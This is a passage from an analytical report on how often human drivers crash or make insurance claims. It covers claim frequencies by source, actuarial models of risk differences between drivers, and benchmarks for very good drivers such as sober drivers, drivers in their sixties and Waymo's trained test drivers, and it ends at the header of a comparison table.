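### National rates for each type of coverage

The Highway Loss Data Institute's figures describe nearly new cars. The figures from Verisk and the regulators' association cover cars of all ages but exclude Texas. The table also includes the claim frequency from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Bodily injury liability coverage* (2025), which lists it as 7.9 with no unit. The unit must be claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, because dividing the average cost of $193 per vehicle year by the average payment of $24,281 gives 0.79 claims per 100 vehicle years.

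| Type of claim | Source and period | Per 100 vehicle years | Years between claims | Per million miles, at 10,300 miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Highway Loss Data Institute, 2022–24 models | 5.9 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Collision | NAIC, 2022 | 5.3 | 19 | 5.2 |
| Collision | Verisk, year to March 2024 | 4.5 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Property damage liability | Highway Loss Data Institute, 2022–24 models | 2.0 | 50 | 1.9 |
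| Property damage liability | Verisk, year to March 2024 | 2.6 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Bodily injury liability | Highway Loss Data Institute, 2022–24 models | 0.79 | 130 | 0.8 |
| Bodily injury liability | NAIC, 2022 | 0.82 | 120 | 0.8 |
| Bodily injury liability | Verisk, year to March 2024 | 0.7 | 140 | 0.7 |
| No-fault injury | Verisk, year to March 2024 | 1.3 | 77 | 1.3 |

Part of the spread in the collision figures comes from the age of the cars. Nearly new cars have more collision claims than the average insured car but fewer property damage claims against them. Their owners are probably more willing to file claims, rather than more likely to crash, because more crashes would raise both rates. An insurer pays no more than the car's market value, so a claim on an old car may pay little after the deductible.

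The datasets also differ. For 2021, the regulators' totals give 5.2 collision claims per 100 car years, while ConsumerAffairs, drawing on the data company Statista, gives 4.2. Verisk calls its latest year preliminary and expects the counts to rise as insurers receive late claims. Verisk's figures also exclude policies for high-risk drivers, and the regulators' figures in the table exclude most drivers whom insurers would not accept through the ordinary market, so both are probably a little low for insured drivers as a whole. These sources support a national estimate of roughly 4.5 to 5.5 collision claims per 100 vehicle years, but not a much more precise one.

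### One collision claim every 17.9 years

Many articles on road safety state that the average driver makes a collision claim once every 17.9 years. News 9 (2020), an Oklahoma broadcaster, repeated it as an estimate from car insurers. The figure traces back to Fox Business' *Here's How Many Car Accidents You'll Have*, an undated article that first appeared on CarInsurance.com. The article cites road statistics from 2009 and claim costs from 2010. It credits the figure to the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, a trade group, without explaining how it was calculated.

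One claim in 17.9 years is 5.6 claims per 100 years, which fits other data from the period. Insurance Journal (2014) published figures from Verisk's Insurance Services Office showing that 5.6% of people with collision coverage made a claim in 2012. The trade group did not necessarily use the same data, and its estimate probably came first. In the Fox Business article, a State Farm spokesman put the interval for the company's customers at 19 years, or 5.3 claims per 100 years. Bankrate, a personal finance site, cites an average of 5.8 from the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body.

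The estimate is therefore sound as a rough collision claim frequency and is still close to current figures, but people don't always use it correctly. Insurers count vehicle years, so a household with two cars should expect a claim about every nine years, however many people drive them. The figure also leaves out crashes where the driver claimed from someone else's insurer.

The article also states that drivers who got their licence at 16 will probably have some kind of crash by 34 "at the latest", but 17.9 years is the average time between claims. If claims arrived at random at this rate, 37% of drivers would have none in their first 17.9 years. The article's other estimate, of three or four accidents in a lifetime, does follow from the rate, since 60 years of driving divided by 17.9 is 3.4.

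### Allstate's 10.9 years between collisions

Allstate's 2026 *America's Best Drivers Report* estimates a much shorter interval, 10.86 years between collisions for the average American driver, based on claims from 2023 and 2024. The estimate was 10.6 years in the 2025 edition, according to Axios' *Twin Cities drivers report crashes roughly every 7 years, data shows* (2025), and 10 years in the 2011 edition, according to Automotive Fleet (2011). Allstate insures about 10% of the American market and publishes the report partly to promote Drivewise, its app for monitoring customers' driving.

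Allstate's interval is shorter than 17.9 years mostly because Allstate counts any crash that leads to a collision claim or a property damage claim, while the 17.9-year figure covers only collision claims. In the 2012 figures, 3.5% of people with liability insurance had a property damage claim against them. Adding that to the 5.6% who made a collision claim gives 9.1 claims per 100 years, or one every 11 years, which is almost exactly Allstate's interval.

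But that sum overcounts crashes, because a driver who causes a crash often has both kinds of claim. More recent data also fit less well. Verisk's rates for the year to March 2024 add up to 7.1 claims per 100 vehicle years, or one every 14 years, while Allstate's interval implies 9.2. Allstate's customers may claim more often than average. The units may also differ, since Allstate gives an interval per driver and its published method does not explain how it calculates this from policies that can cover several cars.

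The time between collisions varies widely by city. In the 2026 edition, drivers go an average of 3.76 years between collisions in Boston and 4.24 in Washington, compared with 14.99 in Brownsville, Texas, and 14.96 in Fort Collins, Colorado. Los Angeles, at 5.99 years, is among the ten worst of the 200 cities. Each claim is counted in the city where the driver lives, even if the crash happened elsewhere.

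These city figures need more caution than the national one. Allstate ranks cities on property damage claims alone, and probably scales the results to the national average before expressing them in years. Without that scaling, Boston's 3.76 years would mean 27 claims per 100 drivers a year, about ten times the national rate for property damage claims.

Collision claims in the regulators' data differ less between places than the collision rates in Allstate's ranking. Allstate puts the rate for Washington drivers at 2.6 times the national average, but in the regulators' data for 2022 the District of Columbia had 10.3 collision claims per 100 car years, or 1.9 times the average. Massachusetts had 1.2 times the average, while Allstate gives Boston, Worcester and Springfield more than twice the average rate. Cities are denser than states, which may explain some of the gap, but three such results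 in one state suggest that local claiming habits or rules also play a part. Allstate warns that its figures for Michigan may not be comparable with other states'.

### Claims compared with police reports

The regulators' data for 2022 imply 5.2 collision claims per million miles, about 50% more than the 3.4 police-reported crashes per million miles for cars and light trucks that year. The claims figure doesn't count drivers who claimed only from the other driver's insurer.

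Adding the two kinds of damage claim gives a rough count of damaged cars, since an owner usually claims either on their own collision coverage or against the other driver. Verisk's rates add up to 6.9 claims per million miles, close to the 7.3 crashed vehicles per million miles estimated from police data after correction for unreported crashes. The two figures agree partly because Blincoe and colleagues used insurance claims to make that correction. The sum also counts some cars twice, when one insurer recovers its costs from another.

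Collision claims also avoid the gaps in police data that probably make Los Angeles County's crash rate look low. California had 6.5 collision claims per 100 car years in 2022, compared with 5.3 nationally. South Dakota had the lowest rate of any state with data, at 3.7.

Liability claims involve a decision about who has to pay, which a count of police-reported crashes does not. This makes them useful for judging how often a driver causes harm, rather than how often the driver is involved in a crash. Insurers, and occasionally courts, make that decision, and settlements can reflect the cost of a dispute as well as the facts.

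Claims are much weaker evidence about injuries. In 2022 Michigan had 0.20 bodily injury liability claims per 100 car years and Louisiana had 2.08, about ten times as many. Their collision claim frequencies were almost the same, at 6.4 and 6.1. Michigan's no-fault law explains much of the difference, because most injured people there claim on their own policies. But Georgia had four times as many bodily injury claims per car year as Iowa, even though both states have ordinary fault rules. The cost of an injury claim also depends on medical prices and lawyers, and the published frequencies count a sprained neck the same as a death.

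The published claim rates include little about how or where crashes happened, and they do not separate freeways from city streets. The Highway Loss Data Institute's database covers only vehicles with personal insurance, so it leaves out taxis and delivery vans on commercial policies.

Claim rates can also change when crash rates do not. The Insurance Research Council (2025), an industry research body, found that the frequency of both kinds of liability claim fell by more than 2% a year from 2002 to 2022, or about a third in total. CollisionWeek's *Collision Claims and Losses Continued Down Trend in First Quarter* (2025) counted 1.37 million collision claims in the first quarter of 2025, 13.8% fewer than a year earlier. By early 2026, collision claims had been falling for twelve quarters, though the decline was slowing (CollisionWeek, 2026).

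Police-reported crashes rose 4% between 2022 and 2024 while claims fell, so safer driving is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Insurance became much more expensive over this period, and average spending per insured car rose 14% in 2023 alone. Higher prices give owners a reason to drop collision coverage, choose a larger deductible or pay for small repairs themselves, all of which reduce claims without preventing crashes.

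Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine, reports that the frequency of paid bodily injury claims rose 11% over two years while property damage claims fell 7.6%. The number of people injured per mile in police data barely changed between 2022 and 2024, so much of the rise probably reflects a larger share of injured people filing claims or getting paid. A human baseline built from bodily injury claims could therefore rise by a tenth in two years with no change in how people drive.

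## The average driver, the typical driver and the claim-free driver

The typical driver probably crashes 15% to 35% less often in a year than the average rate suggests, because a minority of high-risk drivers raise the average. "Typical" here means the median driver in a ranking from safest to riskiest.

Suppose ten drivers each have one car and average 0.059 collision claims a year, the rate for nearly new American cars. Nine of them might make 0.04 claims a year, or one every 25 years, while the tenth makes 0.23, or about one every four years. The median driver's rate is then 0.04, a third below the average. Nine of the ten drivers are better than average, so most people in a survey could correctly say they are better than average.

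### How unevenly crashes fall

Some published figures suggest that a few drivers have about half of the crashes. Samsara, which sells tracking technology to vehicle fleets, reports that the riskiest tenth of drivers in its rankings have 47% of all crashes. *Identifying high-risk commercial truck drivers using a naturalistic approach* (2011) sorted 200 commercial drivers into three groups by their rate of crashes, near-crashes and similar events per mile. The riskiest group drove 7.1% of the miles and had 50.3% of the events.

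The truck study identified its riskiest drivers using the same events it then counted, so some of them may have been unlucky rather than dangerous. In any single week, fewer than 1% of drivers have all the crashes. Ferreira (1971) used that example in *Interpreting Accident Statistics* to criticise a popular claim that 6% of families accounted for at least 45% of accidents. It is more useful to compare the 45% with the share of accidents that the unluckiest 6% would have if everyone were equally likely to crash.

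Ferreira, then at MIT, compared six years of licence records for 7,842 California drivers with what chance would produce if every driver had the same risk. The drivers averaged 0.0822 reported crashes a year. The worst 4% of records contained 25% of the crash involvements, but with equal risk, about 5% of drivers would have had 25% of the involvements by chance alone. The drivers did differ in risk, since 5,147 had no crash and equal risk predicts only 4,789, but most of the apparent concentration was luck.

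Over shorter periods, differences in risk between drivers have almost no effect on the share who are crash-free. Gebers (2003), in *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors*, examined a sample of about 216,000 licence records, 1% of the state's total, for the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Between 1996 and 1998, 86.2% of drivers had no reported crash. If all drivers had had the same risk, 85.6% would have had none, given the sample's average of 0.156 crashes per driver.

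Measuring the same drivers twice helps separate luck from risk. *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculated the rate of crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles for each of 1,809 SHRP 2 volunteers in two consecutive three-month periods. In the first period, 25% of the drivers accounted for 80% of the sum of all drivers' rates. Only 40% of those high-risk drivers were high-risk again in the second period, compared with 18% of the others. Some drivers were consistently riskier, but a three-month record was a poor way to identify them.

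### What a clean record predicts

Many drivers go decades without a claim just by chance. If an average driver makes 0.059 claims a year and claims arrive at random, the probability of making none in a given number of years is e^(−0.059 × years). That is 55% for ten years, 31% for twenty and 17% for thirty.

Gebers tested how well past records predict later crashes by following 184,836 drivers through two three-year periods.

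| Reported crashes, 1993–95 | Drivers | Crashes per driver, 1996–98 | Share with no crash, 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 159,937 | 0.140 | 87% |
| One | 21,990 | 0.211 | 82% |
| Two | 2,576 | 0.296 | 77% |
| Three or more | 333 | 0.456 | 66% |

Drivers with three or more crashes in the first period averaged more than three times as many crashes in the next three years as drivers with none, yet two-thirds of this high-crash group had no crash in those three years. Drivers with no crash in the first period averaged 0.140 crashes in the second, only 7% below the average of 0.151 for everyone in the table. Drivers with six crash-free years then had 13% fewer crashes than average.

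The correlation between a driver's crashes in the two periods was 0.074, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. Traffic citations were a slightly better predictor, at 0.096, probably because they are more common than crashes and so depend less on luck. Counting only crashes for which the driver was responsible lowered the correlation to 0.051. California DMV (2020) summarises an older project that combined 29 predictors and reached a correlation of 0.271.

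Drivers may still differ substantially in risk despite these low correlations. Crashes are rare and partly random, so even someone who knew every driver's true risk could not predict who would crash in a given three-year period.

### The model insurers use

Actuaries, the statisticians who price insurance, have a standard way to work out how much a record should change their estimate of a driver's risk. It assumes that each driver makes claims at random but at their own steady rate, following a Poisson distribution. It also assumes that these rates vary between drivers according to a gamma distribution, which puts most drivers at low rates and a few at much higher ones.

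The gamma distribution has two parameters, the average rate and the shape. A smaller shape means crash rates differ more between drivers. With a very large shape, everyone has nearly the same rate.

With a shape of 1, which makes the arithmetic easy, the median driver's rate is 31% below the average, or 0.041 claims a year when the average is 0.059. About 63% of drivers have below-average rates, and the riskiest tenth make 33% of the claims in the long run.

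The model also gives the rate to expect from a driver with a particular record. The formula, which Constantinescu (2017) sets out in *Bonus Malus Systems in Car Insurance*, can be written as:

expected rate = (shape + claims made) ÷ (shape ÷ average rate + years observed)

With a shape of 1 and an average of 0.059, the shape divided by the average rate is 16.9 years. Before seeing any record, the insurer in effect treats each driver as having made one claim in 16.9 years. The driver's own history then adds to that:

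- After ten years with no claims, the expected rate is 1 ÷ 26.9, or 0.037 claims a year.
- After ten years with one claim, it is 2 ÷ 26.9, or 0.074 claims a year.

Ten claim-free years lower a driver's expected claim rate by 37%, from one claim every 17 years to one every 27. But that is only 9% below the median driver's rate, because most drivers already have below-average rates.

The next table extends the calculation to longer records and adds a shape of 2, under which drivers are more alike.

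| Claim-free years | Share of drivers who achieve this, equal risk | Share who achieve this, shape 1 | Expected claims a year, shape 1 | Expected claims a year, shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 55% | 63% | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 31% | 46% | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| 30 | 17% | 36% | 0.021 | 0.031 |

With a shape of 1, more than a third of drivers would go thirty years without a claim, and their expected rate would still be about a third of the average. With a shape of 2, the expected rate after thirty claim-free years would be roughly half the average. These rates describe the claim-free group, which includes both careful drivers and lucky ones. Estimates for selected groups of good drivers use more information than a claim-free record.

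### How unequal drivers are

The value of a clean record depends on the shape, which researchers estimate by finding the curve that best matches the number of drivers with no crashes, one crash, two crashes and so on. Ferreira got 1.40 from the California records, and between 1.1 and 1.6 from parts of the six years. With a shape of 1.40, the model predicted 5,140 drivers without a crash, compared with the actual 5,147. It also implied that 7% of drivers have a rate of at least one crash every five years and account for 22% of crash involvements.

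In *A Stochastic Approach to Automobile Compensation*, Weber fitted the same model to 148,006 California drivers for 1961 to 1963. The estimate was 1.14 for the whole period and ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 for single years or for men and women separately. Weber also checked the Poisson assumption by grouping drivers by sex, marital status, county, age, convictions and earlier crashes. In 167 of the 193 groups with at least 100 drivers, the crash counts were consistent with every driver in the group having the same crash rate.

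These shapes put the median driver 20% to 35% below the average, but they probably exaggerate how well a driver's record predicts later crashes. In the model, a driver with one earlier crash should have (shape + 1) ÷ shape times as many later crashes as a driver with none, or twice as many if the shape is 1. In Gebers's data, drivers with one earlier crash had 1.51 times as many, which implies a shape of about 2. The data for drivers with two earlier crashes imply nearly the same shape.

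One likely reason is that a driver's risk changes. People move house, take jobs with longer commutes, and grow older, so their past record is an imperfect guide to their future risk. Weber's estimates shifted from year to year, which he took to mean that individual rates change. With a shape of 2, the median driver is 16% below the average, the riskiest tenth have about 25% of the crashes, and ten claim-free years lower the expected claim rate by 23% instead of 37%.

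All three sets of data are decades old, come from one state and count reported crashes per licensed driver. Insurers count claims on policies, so the distribution in an insurer's portfolio could have a different shape.

Insurers apply the same reasoning when they give a discount for claim-free years. In many countries they use a bonus-malus system, which also raises the premium after a claim. Pinquet, who studied French policies, describes how such a system follows from the Poisson and gamma assumptions. With a gamma shape of 1 and 0.059 claims a year, the discount on the part of the premium that pays for claims would be 6% after one claim-free year, 23% after five and 37% after ten. With a shape of 2, it would be 3%, 13% and 23%.

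Some drivers pay for small repairs themselves to keep a discount, which actuaries call bonus hunger. *The True Claim Amount and Frequency Distribution of a Bonus-Malus System* (Paris, 2000) treats the claim counts in an insurer's files as distorted by this habit and estimates the true counts. A claim-free record is therefore weaker evidence of good driving than a crash-free one.

### Why mileage confuses the record

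Counting claim-free years also favors people who drive less. Suppose two drivers are equally safe per mile, each with 5.7 collision claims per million miles, but one drives 3,000 miles a year and the other 20,000. The first would average 0.017 claims a year and have an 84% chance of ten claim-free years. The second would average 0.114 claims a year and have a 32% chance. An insurer looking only at claims per year would conclude that the first is a much better driver.

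Surveys show the same pattern. YouGov found that 35% of Americans who drive less than once a week had ever made a car insurance claim, compared with 48% of weekly drivers and 54% to 56% of those who drive three or more days a week. Age complicates the comparison, since older people have had more years to make a claim. Among drivers aged 19 to 29, 23% had ever made one, compared with more than half of those aged 45 and over.

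Mileage also affects comparisons between groups. In Gebers's sample, men had 25% more reported crashes per driver than women, and Gebers attributes much of the gap to men driving more miles. Crash rates also vary by place, and Weber found 0.241 crashes per driver over three years in Los Angeles and San Francisco counties, compared with 0.147 in California's less populous counties.

Dividing each driver's crashes by their mileage does not fully correct for differences in how much people drive. *The Accident Liability of Car Drivers*, a British study of more than 18,500 drivers, found that a driver's expected number of accidents depends mainly on annual mileage, age and experience, but is not proportional to mileage. One reason may be that people who drive a lot do a larger share of their driving on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

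A given number of claim-free years is stronger evidence of safe driving when the driver covered more miles. If drivers' claim rates per mile followed a gamma distribution with a shape of 1, ten claim-free years would lower the expected rate of someone who drives 20,000 miles a year from 5.7 to 2.7 claims per million miles. The expected rate of someone who drives 3,000 miles a year would fall only to 4.9, because even poor drivers often go 30,000 miles without a claim.

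Insurers have begun to collect the missing information. Traditional pricing relies mostly on demographics and claims history, while newer policies also use recorded distance, speed and braking (He and Mintz, 2026, *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data*). But insurers seldom publish these data. Goodall found no public dataset that ranks drivers by crashes per mile, and noted that people with the cleanest licence records may not drive at all. SHRP 2 did measure mileage, but it recorded only 1,148 crashes, too few to rank most of its participants.

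The 15% to 35% gap between the median and the average therefore applies to crashes per year. Some of that gap exists because a minority of people drive much more than others, so the gap per mile could be smaller. It could also be larger if many high-risk drivers drive few miles. Self-driving fleets report crashes per mile, so nobody can yet tell from public records exactly where a given fleet would rank among human drivers.

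## How much less often very good drivers crash

Very good drivers probably have a third to a half fewer crashes per mile than the average driver. The size of the gap depends on whether "very good" means being sober, rested and attentive, belonging to an age group that crashes little, going decades without a claim, or driving for a living after special training. Waymo engineers have also simulated an ideal driver who never looks away from danger, but their work does not produce a crash rate.

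### Sober, rested, attentive and cautious

The same person can drive well on one trip and badly on the next. The SHRP 2 recordings can be used to compare good and bad driving, because analysts noted any impairment, distraction or error by the driver in 905 crashes and in 19,732 short recordings of driving without a crash.

Goodall used these reviews to estimate a crash rate for "model" driving, which is sober, rested, attentive and cautious all at once. Model drivers had 12.3% of the crashes. To turn that share into a rate, Goodall also needed the share of all driving that was model driving, and worked it out from the SHRP 2 figures for distraction:

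- Distracted drivers had 68.3% of the crashes and did 51.93% of the driving. Their crash rate was therefore 0.683 ÷ 0.5193, or 1.32 times the average.
- The SHRP 2 researchers had estimated that distracted drivers crash twice as often as model drivers (an odds ratio of 2). Model drivers must then crash at half of 1.32, or 0.66 times the average rate.
- If 12.3% of crashes happen at 0.66 times the average rate, model driving makes up 0.123 ÷ 0.66, or about 18.7%, of all driving.
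- The average driver therefore crashes 0.187 ÷ 0.123, or about 1.5, times as often as a model driver.

Dividing the average SHRP 2 rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles by 1.5 gives 13.5, which is a third lower. At that rate, a model driver would go about 74,000 miles between crashes instead of 49,500. The result depends entirely on the distraction figures, because the 12.3% cancels out between the last two steps.

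Goodall also estimated the rate for each good quality separately.

| Driving in SHRP 2 | Crashes per million miles | Reduction from average |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | – |
| Sober | 20.1 | 0.5% |
| Rested | 20.1 | 0.6% |
| Cautious | 14.8 | 27% |
| Attentive | 13.5 | 33% |
| Model (all four) | 13.5 | 33% |
| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 | 67% |

Drivers with a child in the back had half the crash rate of model drivers. The child may make them more careful, but people also tend to drive children at safer times and on familiar routes, so care doesn't explain the whole difference.

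Attentive and model drivers both have an estimated crash rate of 13.5 per million miles. This is suspicious, because attentive drivers include some who are tired, drunk or careless, and model drivers include none. If the rates were really equal, carelessness would add no risk for someone who is paying attention, yet cautious drivers as a whole crash 27% less than average. The most likely explanation is that model driving makes up more than 18.7% of all driving, in which case its crash rate is below 13.5.

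If the benefits of attention and caution multiplied together, the rate would be about 9.9 crashes per million miles, roughly half the average. It could not be much below 5, because model driving can make up at most the 48% of driving that was free of distraction. Driving in a good state therefore probably cuts the crash rate by more than a third.

### Why the gain is not larger

Most SHRP 2 crashes were minor. In many, the car briefly left the road, which can also happen to a sober, attentive driver who misjudges a bend.

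Other drivers also cause many of the crashes that a good driver has. SHRP 2 volunteers were struck from behind about 3.6 times per million miles, and a model driver can do little to prevent that. If model drivers are struck at the same rate, these crashes make up more than a quarter of their 13.5 crashes per million miles.

Goodall points out that careless drivers would still run into a driver who made no errors. So NHTSA's often-quoted estimate that driver error contributes to 94% of crashes does not mean that an error-free driver would crash 94% less often.

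The gain is probably larger for serious crashes. Goodall applied the same one-third reduction to deaths, but alcohol matters far more in fatal crashes than in minor ones. According to *Fatality Facts 2024 Older people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 5,366 (31%) of the 17,197 car, pickup and SUV drivers aged 16 and over who died in crashes in 2024 had a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08%, the legal limit in most states.

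Drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles. Even if that share were as high as 3%, drivers below the legal alcohol limit would die about 29% less often per mile than the average driver. Their death rate still includes sober drivers killed when drunk drivers hit them. In SHRP 2, however, sobriety lowered the overall crash rate by only 0.5%.

Alcohol raises the risk steeply, especially for young drivers. *Teenagers*, a research summary by Weast for IIHS, cites an estimate that drivers aged 16 to 20 with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% to 0.099% are 32 times as likely to die in a single-vehicle crash as sober drivers of the same age. Excessive speed is a factor in almost a third of teenagers' fatal crashes.

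Nobody has as good a figure for distraction, because police often cannot tell whether a driver was looking at the road. SHRP 2 recorded distraction well but covered too few miles to measure deaths. Sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers therefore probably cut their risk of a serious crash by more than a third, though this has not been proven.

### Drivers in their fifties and sixties

Drivers in their sixties have the fewest police-reported crashes per mile, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). The foundation, which motor clubs and insurers help fund, divided the number of crashes in 2014 and 2015 by mileage from a national survey of drivers. The all-ages rates in the table are total crashes divided by total miles, excluding drivers of unknown age.

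| Driver's age | Police-reported crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 18–19 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 2.47 |
| 20–24 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.15 |
| 25–29 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 30–39 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| 40–49 | 3.1 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 50–59 | 3.2 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 60–69 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| 70–79 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
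| 80 and over | 4.3 | 1.31 | 3.85 |
| All ages | 3.7 | 1.05 | 1.47 |

Drivers in their sixties had 36% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than average, or one every 415,000 miles instead of one every 267,000. Part of that gap is due to young drivers, who raise the average. People under 30 drove 22% of the miles and had 36% of the crashes. Drivers aged 30 to 59 crashed about 15% less often per mile than average, so drivers in their sixties crashed only about a quarter less often than that middle group.

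IIHS has newer figures by age for fatal crashes. In 2022, drivers averaged 2.5 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. The rate was lowest, at 1.4, for drivers aged 50 to 54, but it was 2.2 for those aged 45 to 49 and 1.6 for those aged 40 to 44. Risk is unlikely to rise and fall like that between neighbouring age groups, so much of the variation is probably survey noise.

Figures for broader groups of drivers are more reliable. Based on data in IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026), women aged 30 to 69 had 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 42% below the average, and men of the same ages had 2.1.

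These 2022 rates are too high because the travel survey used to calculate them undercounted miles driven. It found 1.84 trillion, while the Federal Highway Administration's total for cars and light trucks that year was 2.82 trillion. Comparisons between age and sex groups still hold if each group left out a similar share of its miles.

Fatal crash rates are also a poor guide to how well old people drive. Drivers aged 80 and over had 2.6 times the average rate of fatal crashes in 2014 and 2015, but only 15% more police-reported crashes. In *Older drivers*, another IIHS summary, Cox attributes the high death rate mainly to frailty, since an impact that bruises a younger person can kill an older one. Cox also warns that crash rates per mile may exaggerate the risk of older drivers because they drive less and do more of their driving on city streets.

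Insurance claims support the idea that people in their sixties are the safest drivers. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers aged 65 to 69 made the fewest collision claims per insured vehicle year and had the fewest property damage claims against them. Low mileage could explain their low claim rate per year, but not their low crash rate per mile.

Experience explains some of the difference between age groups. Weast reports that drivers aged 16 to 19 have over four times as many police-reported crashes per mile as those aged 20 and over, and that the risk is particularly high in the first months after getting a licence. Older drivers are also less likely to drink and drive. Among drivers who died in 2024, 38% of those aged 16 to 59 had at least 0.08% alcohol in their blood, compared with 23% of those in their sixties and 10% of those aged 70 and over.

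Better control of the car seems to matter less. According to Weast, courses in skid control and other advanced skills appear to increase crashes, particularly among young men, perhaps by making them overconfident. A course that taught new drivers to recognise hazards had no significant effect on crashes overall, although young men who took it had 24% fewer.

### Decades without a claim

A long claim-free record should identify good drivers better than age does, because it reflects each person's own driving. Under the insurers' model, drivers with thirty claim-free years would make claims at about a third to a half of the average rate. This estimate comes from a formula, and published sources seldom break claim rates down by length of claim-free record.

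German car insurance prices provide an indirect check. Insurers there put each customer in a no-claims class (*Schadenfreiheitsklasse*) based on years without a claim, and charge a percentage of a base premium that depends on the class. *Schadenfreiheitsklasse im Überblick*, from Volkswagen's financial services arm (VWFS), sets the liability premium at 32% of the base after 14 claim-free years and half that, 16%, after 50.

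In the insurers' model, if drivers average 0.059 claims a year, a driver with 50 claim-free years would have 46% of the expected claim rate of a driver with 14 claim-free years if the shape is 1, and 57% if it is 2. The German discount falls between those figures, even though the 0.059 comes from American collision claims.

The 16% does not show that these drivers are six times safer than average, because it is a share of the base premium, which is not the price an average driver pays. The scale also lists prices rather than claim rates, and an insurer may give a large discount to keep a loyal customer. Most people with 50 claim-free years are in their late sixties or older, when many people drive less.

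### Trained drivers

Waymo's test drivers provide one of the few crash records for trained people driving ordinary cars. The company sent out cars under full human control to collect data before and alongside its driverless service. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared the liability claims against Waymo's cars with Swiss Re's claim rates for private cars in the same postcodes. Three of the six authors worked for Swiss Re and the other three for Waymo, according to the journal version (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024).

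The trained drivers drove 14.4 million miles manually. Insurance Journal reports that they had 2.22 property damage claims per million miles, 34% fewer than the human baseline of 3.34. Their bodily injury claims were 45% below the baseline.

The researchers kept this driving separate from tests of the self-driving software so that the software's mistakes would not count against the human drivers. They did not count a crash as manual driving if the software had been on at any point in the five seconds before impact. They also excluded crashes that happened after a human took over if the software had put the car in danger.

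These rates come from few claims. The drivers had 32 property damage claims in 14.4 million miles, or 2.22 per million, where the baseline predicts about 48. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 6% to 55%. Injury claims are rarer still. If their baseline was close to the 1.11 per million miles that Di Lillo and colleagues used for driverless trips, the drivers had about 9 where 16 would be expected, a difference that could be due to chance.

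Training may not explain the whole difference either. These drivers were working under strict safety rules, and the company's cars were probably newer than most private ones. Newer cars tend to have fewer property damage claims.

Waymo's trained drivers had about two-thirds as many liability claims as ordinary drivers. A driver who made no mistakes would have almost none, so professional training and supervision evidently prevent some mistakes but leave most of them.

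Truck and bus drivers have special licences too, but their records are harder to interpret. Goodall compiled American crash rates for 2008 to 2017.

| Vehicle | Crashes per million miles | Crashes per million hours | People outside the vehicle killed per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2.1 | 59 | 0.8 |
| Large trucks | 1.3 | 59 | 1.2 |
| Buses | 4.1 | 47 | 1.6 |

Trucks crash 39% less often than cars per mile but equally often per hour, because they do much of their driving on freeways, where they cover many miles in an hour. Buses crash almost twice as often as cars per mile but 22% less often per hour, because they average about 11 mph in busy streets. How professional drivers rank therefore depends on whether crashes are counted per mile or per hour. Deaths of people outside the vehicle reflect the weight of trucks and buses and the number of pedestrians around them, as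 well as the driver's skill.

### A simulated driver who never looks away

Waymo's engineers call their ideal human driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a crash unless somebody brakes or steers. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes NIEON as a driver that "simply does not exist in the human population", because every real person sometimes gets tired or looks away.

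NIEON is a computer model with two parts, one of which predicts when a driver reacts. Earlier researchers usually measured reaction times by telling people to respond to a signal, such as a brake light coming on. But drivers in real traffic aren't told about a danger in advance, and it is often unclear when the danger began.

Waymo's engineers instead used recordings of everyday driving. One part of their model estimates the driver's reaction time, measured from when events first depart from what the driver expected. It gives a shorter time for a sudden danger, such as the car in front braking hard, than for a gradual one, such as a gap closing slowly. The other part predicts the braking or swerving that follows.

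The engineers tested NIEON and Waymo's self-driving software on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, putting each in the position of a driver responding to a danger. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. Those percentages would fit 5 and 6 crashes out of 8, or 10 and 12 out of 16, so the software's lead may be only one or two crashes.

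A driver's crash rate depends on how many conflicts they get into per mile and on the share of those conflicts that end in a crash. The paper behind the test, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, measures only how well a driver avoids a crash once a conflict has begun, so it doesn't show that an ideal human would crash 62.5% less often than an average one. All four authors worked for Waymo.

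The choice of crashes also exaggerates NIEON's advantage over an average driver. Every conflict in the test had ended in a death, so the real drivers had failed every time. Another ordinary driver in the same position would have avoided some of those crashes.

A driver who always pays attention would slow down early and never get into some of these conflicts, but the test does not count this benefit for NIEON. Waymo's software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without urgent manoeuvres. The fatal crashes in the test also don't show how often NIEON would have the minor crashes that make up most of a driver's record. Without data on all of this, NIEON's results cannot be converted into crashes per million miles.

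### How the figures compare

The last column of the table divides the average driver's rate by the good driver's. These advantages overlap, so they should not be multiplied together. For example, drivers in their sixties are safer partly because fewer of them drink and drive, so a sober 65-year-old does not get the full benefit of both age and sobriety.

| Very good driver | Event | Good driver | Average driver | Times safer |
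|---|---|---|---|---|
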